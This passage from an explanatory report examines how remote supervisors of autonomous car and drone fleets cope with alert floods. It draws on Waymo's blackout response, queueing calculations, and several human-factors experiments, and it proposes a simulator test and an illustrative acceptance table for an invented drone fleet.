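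A mistake in a group decision affects every vehicle in the group. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the report by Markey's office. A supervisor who made the same mistake for 40 cars would cause 40 violations. Applying the instruction to a few vehicles first would catch some errors and take little time. Software should also exclude from the group any vehicle that has another serious alert, because a drone with a failing motor may not reach the landing site that suits the others.

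Waymo's blackout marking is a more cautious version of the idea. It gives the cars information about the region, but each car still decides whether to cross. This should reduce requests without forcing every car to act the same way, although the marked area could be wrong or become outdated as power returns.

### Reserve staff and help from colleagues

The hypothetical fleet would need six supervisors to clear 50 alerts within 15 minutes. On a normal day, they would each spend about 3% of their time on alerts, so few companies would pay for all six to wait. The extra supervisors would have to be people with other work, such as trainers or managers, who can stop what they are doing.

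Missy Cummings, whose research on the limits of drone operators was described earlier and who later advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, a Reuters article reprinted in Insurance Journal. Waymo says it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call, but it does not say how many of them could respond to the cars' requests for help.

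Reserves fail if they arrive too late, or if the same event stops them from working. Waymo's buildings lost power in the blackout, so a backup office in the same city might have lost it too. People who rarely do the job will also be slow at it, for the reason Bainbridge gave about operators who seldom intervene. The reserve also needs people on the road, because remote staff can't tow a car, and people to answer the telephone.

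Colleagues already on duty can help sooner. Suppose ten copies of the invented fleet, each with its own supervisor, operate in different cities and share their alerts. If 50 drones in one city raise alerts together, the ten supervisors can clear them in about nine minutes. The nine who don't know that city may be slower. If they take three minutes per alert instead of 90 seconds, the surge will last about 17 minutes.

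Sharing alerts between cities works only for a local surge. If a software fault hits all ten cities, each supervisor has 50 alerts again, and the queues take 91 minutes to clear. Even a local surge can make vehicles in other cities wait longer. At each handover, the new supervisor may not know what the first one has tried, or each may think the other is dealing with the vehicle. The software should therefore show one named person as responsible for each vehicle, and change the name only when the new person accepts.

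### Shrinking or pausing the service

A company can limit how many vehicles a surge affects. If only 25 of the hypothetical drones are flying when the signal fails, one supervisor needs 41 minutes to clear the queue, the same time two supervisors need with 50 drones.

Pausing service after the surge has started helps much less. Even if it prevented every new alert, the supervisor would still have 50 waiting, which would take 75 minutes to clear. The San Francisco reports fit this pattern, since they peaked in the two hours after Waymo suspended its service. Cars already out still had to park or return through the same streets.

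Waymo acted earlier during a storm on 18 November 2026. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got into trouble, one of them blocking a flooded junction. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, wrote that several cars had caused traffic jams. The smaller fleet probably limited the damage, but we can't know how many cars would otherwise have got stuck. Reducing the fleet early also requires a forecast, which isn't available for events such as a substation fire.

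The company must also decide where the vehicles should go. Sending them all to the depot adds traffic to streets that may already be jammed, while leaving them where they are may block those streets. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back in waves. This works only if the cars can find legal parking near the affected area and have enough charge to wait there.

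Managers are likely to hesitate, because a pause costs money and leaves customers without a ride. The city's metro and light-rail services had also cut back during the blackout, so some people had few other ways to travel. A rule agreed in advance could make the decision faster. In the invented fleet, if a drone can hold safely for 15 minutes, a supervisor with ten alerts waiting has no time to spare, so the company could stop launching drones when five are waiting. This would delay some parcels, because the company would sometimes stop launches for a short burst of alerts that would have cleared by itself.

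Rules like this also need to change as the fleet grows. Waymo's confirmation checks, for example, had worked in smaller outages but broke down when hundreds of cars used them at once. SFMTA asked regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and to make companies update those plans as they expand.

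## Testing whether detection helps the supervisor

The calculations so far predict how quickly alerts will pile up, but they can't show whether a detector helps a supervisor do the job better. Finding that out requires a test with people that can reveal harm as well as benefit.

### Why detector accuracy is not enough

A supplier can run a detector on recorded flights and report how many problems it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Both figures measure only the software. In the invented fleet, they stay the same as the number of drones rises from 50 to 250, but the share of real problems that the detector catches and the supervisor reaches within five minutes falls from 94% to 42%.

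*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns a one-sentence request into routes for up to five drones, then picks out images that may show an incident. Its developers note that even if the software usually finds the incident, the operator may have to look through dozens of images. They consider ranking the images and grouping similar ones as important as accuracy. In 5 of the 11 failed missions, the planned routes did not pass over the incident, so better image recognition would not have helped. The developers have not yet tested whether operators would catch such errors, or how much work catching them would take.

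An alert can also be correct but make no difference. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) counted how often an alert led a person to step in and the robot then made progress. This happened with 47% of ordinary alerts, which sounded when the robot stopped moving or stopped covering new ground. The researchers also replayed each of 40 moments from simulated missions with and without simulated human help. The robot explored about 8 square metres more with help. A drone company could replay recorded faults the same way to find out which alerts led to an action that changed the outcome.

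### A test that could reveal harm

For the invented fleet, a suitable test might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

- Twelve supervisors each do six four-hour sessions in a simulator, with 50, 100 and 200 drones, once with the detector and once without it at each size.
- Alerts rise with the fleet, from about 7 an hour to 14 and then 28, and most of them are false.
- Real problems are as rare as in normal operation, at one an hour for every 50 drones.
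- Each session includes one problem that the detector misses.
- At an unannounced moment in each session, ten drones lose their navigation signal together.

Testing the same supervisors with and without the detector keeps differences between people from being mistaken for effects of the detector. Half of them should start with the detector, and the order of the fleet sizes should vary too, because a supervisor who has just handled 200 drones may find 100 easy. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watch a seven-second clip of a drone swarm, name the colour of a drone that vanished and rate their workload. The analysis accounts for the size of the swarm in the previous clip. In the Wing simulation, by contrast, the busier session always came second.

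The problem that the detector misses provides the most direct check for harm. It looks the same on the screen and triggers no alert in both conditions. If supervisors find it less often when they have the detector, the detector has made them worse at monitoring, perhaps because they are busy with alerts or because they assume that no alert means no problem. One miss per session is five times the normal rate with 50 drones, but at the normal rate all 12 supervisors together would face only two or three such problems, which is too few to learn from.

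Real problems should be rare because people watch differently when they expect one at any moment. Keeping them rare requires a long test. The 12 supervisors would spend 288 hours in the simulator, and the 48 hours with the detector and 50 drones would contain only 48 real problems, not counting the lost signals.

Comparing the detector with no detector is also too easy a test for a large fleet. Nobody can watch 200 drones unaided, so almost any detector would be better than none. The company should therefore add a third condition with a realistic alternative, such as its existing fixed-limit alarms or the stricter detector setting. This would bring the total to 432 hours.

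### What to measure

| Measure | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Real problems that nobody found in time | Whether the person and the software together keep the fleet safe |
| Time from the start of a problem until the supervisor notices it | How much of the available time has gone before anyone starts work on it |
| Time from noticing a problem to resolving it | Whether the alert and the screen give enough information for a diagnosis |
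| Number of alerts waiting, and the age of the oldest | Whether the supervisor is keeping up |
| Rated workload | Strain that good results can hide for a while |
| Share of problems handled before an alert | How much proactive monitoring is left |

Researchers often start timing too late. Jiang and colleagues measured recovery time from the alert, which leaves out however long the robot had already been in trouble. Dahiya and colleagues' interruption experiment had the same flaw. A simulator can record when each problem began, so a company running its own test has no reason to leave out the time before the alert.

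When a supervisor noticed something is harder to measure, because people can see a problem well before they click on it. NASA's research control station records the time of every action and the screen position of each vehicle icon over time, so that researchers can match them to eye-tracking data. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes this feature and two early usability studies, one with six operators and the other with seven. The operators rated the station highly, but each controlled only one vehicle, so the ratings don't show how well it would work with 50. Eye tracking is also limited, because a supervisor can look straight at a drone without noticing that it is off course.

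The share of problems that supervisors handle before an alert is easy to misread because it depends on when the alert comes. If a new version of the detector raises its alerts five minutes earlier, supervisors have less time to act first and the share will fall, even if they watch the fleet as carefully as before. Alert timing doesn't affect how supervisors handle problems that the detector misses, because those trigger no alert. The test should also count unnecessary interventions, because a supervisor could raise the share by diverting every drone that looks slightly odd.

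### Signs of a flood

A queue of alerts is a warning sign if it is longer at the end of each hour than at the start, or if it has not cleared when the next burst arrives. A long queue just after a burst is not a bad sign if it soon clears.

Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, calculated how such queues grow when one pilot makes the radio calls for several air taxis. They took the average call length, about 14 seconds, from an earlier NASA experiment with people, and simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size.

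| Air taxis per pilot | Utilisation | Average wait before a call | Longest queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds | 1.4 calls |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds | 2.9 calls |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds | 5.3 calls |

In one simulated period with 12 aircraft, the pilot went 11.5 minutes without a break. The simulated figures are a best case, because switching between aircraft took no time in the model. In the experiment with people, pilots with 12 aircraft rated their workload near the top of the scale.

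Average utilisation can fail to show a flood of alerts. Saephan and Sadler plotted nine of their simulated periods. For a given number of aircraft, the queue had longer peaks in the least busy period than in the typical one, because the calls came in clusters. A company should therefore also track the longest queue and the longest stretch without a break.

Another sign is that supervisors dismiss alerts without reading them. Software can record when someone closes an alert within, say, two seconds and without opening the vehicle's view. Some of these dismissals will be right, because the supervisor already knew about the problem or recognised a false alarm. The company needs to check how many of the dismissed alerts were for real problems, and whether quick dismissals become more common as the queue gets longer.

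The hardest sign to see is that supervisors find unalerted problems late. In a simulator, the company knows when each problem began, but in real operation someone has to work out from the flight records when it first became visible. If supervisors find these problems late even in quiet hours, the more likely cause is boredom, a poor display or too much trust in the detector. Flooding is more likely if the delays grow with the queue.

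### The Aalborg experiment

Bahodi and colleagues, at Aalborg University in Denmark, compared the same people with and without warnings at two fleet sizes. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, and analysed the results of 21. (The other one preferred to watch the robots and not intervene.)

Each participant monitored groups of three and six simulated robots, both with and without warnings, for 2.5 minutes per condition. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its planned path at an angle of 15 degrees. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already selected it in a list and clicked on a point where it should rejoin the path. When warnings were on, an orange icon appeared beside a drifting robot in the list. A red icon marked stopped robots in every condition, so the experiment compared early warnings with late ones rather than with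 no alerts.

With six robots, the warnings cut the median number of stops from two to zero, and participants responded to drifting robots about 2 seconds faster. With three robots, they responded about 1 second faster, but the number of stops did not clearly differ. Participants also reported a lower mental load with warnings and found looking for important information less tiring.

Some slow responses did no harm because the robots recovered by themselves. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18% of drifts ended this way, compared with 0% in the other three conditions. Several participants said they had not reached the robot in time. A fleet test should count such recoveries separately, because another vehicle might not recover.

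The warnings also changed where people looked. More than half of the participants said that with warnings, they used the map mainly to steer robots back to their paths, not to monitor them. One described returning to the list after dealing with a warning and finding that another robot had gone astray. Bahodi and colleagues concluded that people responded faster but lost their overview, although the study did not test what participants knew about the other robots.

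This is good evidence that accurate early warnings help beginners keep up with more robots. It does not test flooding, because the extra robots brought no extra problems. With six robots, each drifted half as often, and participants rated the robots as more capable. The warnings were also always right, so nobody had to spend time on false ones.

### Hazards on the ground and in the air

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring a self-driving car with monitoring a drone. The 18 participants, all postgraduates or research staff, monitored one simulated vehicle at a time. After about ten seconds, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in from different directions almost at once. Participants then reported, with no time limit, how many vehicles there were,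 where they came from and in what order.

Participants received the information from screens, a vibrating vest, or both. They had to learn what the vibrations meant. The position of a vibration on the back indicated the direction of the approaching vehicle, even when that vehicle was straight ahead. With the drone, an extra vibration on the chest or abdomen meant that the other aircraft was higher or lower. Each participant did three trials in each of the six conditions and rated their awareness and workload after every trial.

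| Source of information | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. This may have been due to the number of positions hazards could come from rather than to flying, since the drone had 14 positions at three heights and the car had eight. The vest raised awareness, with or without the screens, and had no measurable effect on workload. Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest helps without adding to workload, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase.

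In fleet tests, a busier scene can lower the awareness score of someone who knows just as much as before. This is because the score adds ratings of how well people understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation was. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to people's confidence than to their knowledge. A company would learn more by pausing the simulation and asking factual questions, such as which drones can't get home on their remaining charge.

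Wang and colleagues did not vary the alert rate. A single sound announced every hazard, there were no false alarms, and participants had only one vehicle to think about. Their experiment helps in choosing between a screen and a vest, but it can't show whether either would still work during alert flooding.

### Experiments that changed the number of alerts

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that included a small surge of requests. Its 23 participants, none with experience of remote operation, guided simulated automated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. The software could present up to seven requests, but in pilot tests four were already very demanding.

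As the number of requests rose from one to four, the average workload rating rose from 5.5 to 9.5 on a 20-point scale. Participants also left more requests unresolved and kept stopped cars waiting longer. The increase in waiting time depended on the controls. Cars waited least when participants could choose from paths that the software suggested, and most when they had to draw a path with the mouse. The number of unresolved requests also rose most steeply when participants had to draw paths. The results of a surge test may therefore not hold after the company changes the controls.

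All of these requests were real and every car on the screen needed help, so the participants never had to work out which alerts mattered or watch other vehicles in the meantime.

Jiang and colleagues did vary the number of alerts. Twenty people, mostly beginners, supervised one real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking whether it had labelled objects correctly. Each did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot raised no alerts. In another, it raised the ordinary alerts for stopping or making no progress. In the third, it raised alerts when software trained on earlier missions predicted that a person's help was likely to make a difference.

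| | No alerts | Ordinary alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | Not applicable | 14 seconds | 11 seconds |

The learned alerts led to the most exploration and the lowest workload. The difference in recovery time could have been due to chance. An average session with either kind of alert would count as a flood by the usual industrial definition of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Yet people rated their workload lower with alerts than without them. They said that alerts saved them from constantly checking the robot, especially while they were busy with the objects.

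The time per alert probably explains this. Seventeen alerts at 14 seconds each take up about four of the ten minutes, and the robot is driving for part of that time. At 90 seconds each, they would take more than 25 minutes.

The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer alerts from the effect of better ones, because the learned software changed both. Jiang and colleagues also reported the area explored per alert, which was much higher with the learned alerts. Companies should be careful with such measures, because they improve whenever the software raises fewer alerts, including when it fails to flag a real problem. The researchers left adding robots to future work. A direct test of flooding would need to combine their variation in alerts with several vehicles, each raising its own false alarms.

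### An acceptance table for the invented fleet

An acceptance table sets out the results a system must achieve before the company uses it. The limits below are illustrative and have no regulatory standing. The results in the first two rows come from the queue calculations, and the rest are invented to show how a company might read them. "In time" means before the moment the drone is in danger, which the simulator defines for each problem.

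| Measure, with one supervisor | Illustrative limit | 50 drones | 100 drones | 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that wait more than 5 minutes | At most 5% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Time to clear the queue after ten drones lose their signal | At most 30 minutes | 18 minutes | 23 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Real problems resolved in time with the detector | At least 90% | 94% | 91% | 66% |
| Real problems resolved in time without the detector | Fewer than with it | 81% | 60% | 31% |
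| Problems the detector misses that supervisors find in time, out of 12 | At least as many as without the detector | 9 with, 9 without | 7 with, 8 without | 2 with, 5 without |
| Real alerts dismissed unread | At most 2% | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| Average rated workload (0 to 100) | At most 55 | 35 | 46 | 68 |

The fleet of 50 drones meets every limit. The fleet of 200 meets only the limit that requires supervisors to resolve more problems with the detector than without it. A company that made only this comparison would have approved one supervisor for 200 drones, even though supervisors did not resolve a third of the problems in time.

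With 100 drones, the fleet fails one limit by a single problem, 7 against 8. With 12 sessions in each condition, chance could easily explain that difference, or even one of 2 against 5. To have an 80% probability of detecting a drop from 75% to 50% in the share of missed problems that supervisors find, the company would need about 58 sessions with the detector and 58 without, or 464 hours at one fleet size. It could save time by including several missed problems in each session, but supervisors would then learn to expect them.

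A cautious company might start with one supervisor for 50 drones and run more sessions with 100. It should set the limits before seeing any results, and base them on how long each kind of problem can safely wait. It should look at each supervisor's results separately, because an average of 94% could include someone who resolves only 75% of problems in time.

### What to check again after a change

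A test result applies to the fleet, software and working conditions that the company tested. Different changes call for different checks:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| More drones for each supervisor | Waiting times, the busiest ten minutes and recovery from a surge |
| New routes, a new city or a new season | False alarms for each indicator |
| New flight software | False alarms, and whether known faults still look abnormal |
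| New detector version or threshold | Alerts and misses on the same recorded flights |
| New screen, controls or alert filter | Time per alert, unread dismissals and recovery from a surge |
| New duties or shift patterns for supervisors | Time available for alerts, rated workload and unalerted problems |

Even a small expansion of the invented fleet, from 100 drones to 120, would raise the share of alerts that wait more than five minutes from 4% to 6%, which is over the illustrative limit. The company can calculate this before it adds any drones, and then compare the prediction with the waits it records.

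The company can check the false alarm rate quickly. The original fleet of 50 raises about 144 false alarms in a day of continuous flying, and if they arrive independently, the daily count will mostly fall between 120 and 168. A count of 200 on the day after an update would be a good reason to go back to the old version while the company investigates. If false alarms come in bunches, the normal range is wider, so the company should calculate the range from its own records.

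Missed faults need a different test, because a rise from one every 20 hours to one every 10 could go unnoticed for weeks. The company can keep recordings of past faults, including some that the detector once missed, and test every new version of the detector on them before release. A version that catches all the old faults may still miss new kinds, so the company should add recordings from each new incident.

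Recordings can't show how supervisors will react to the new version. After a major change, some supervisors should therefore repeat the simulator test in a shorter form, with one surge and at least one problem that the detector misses. Minor changes can add up to a major one, so the company could also repeat the full test whenever the number of drones per supervisor has grown by half since the last full test.
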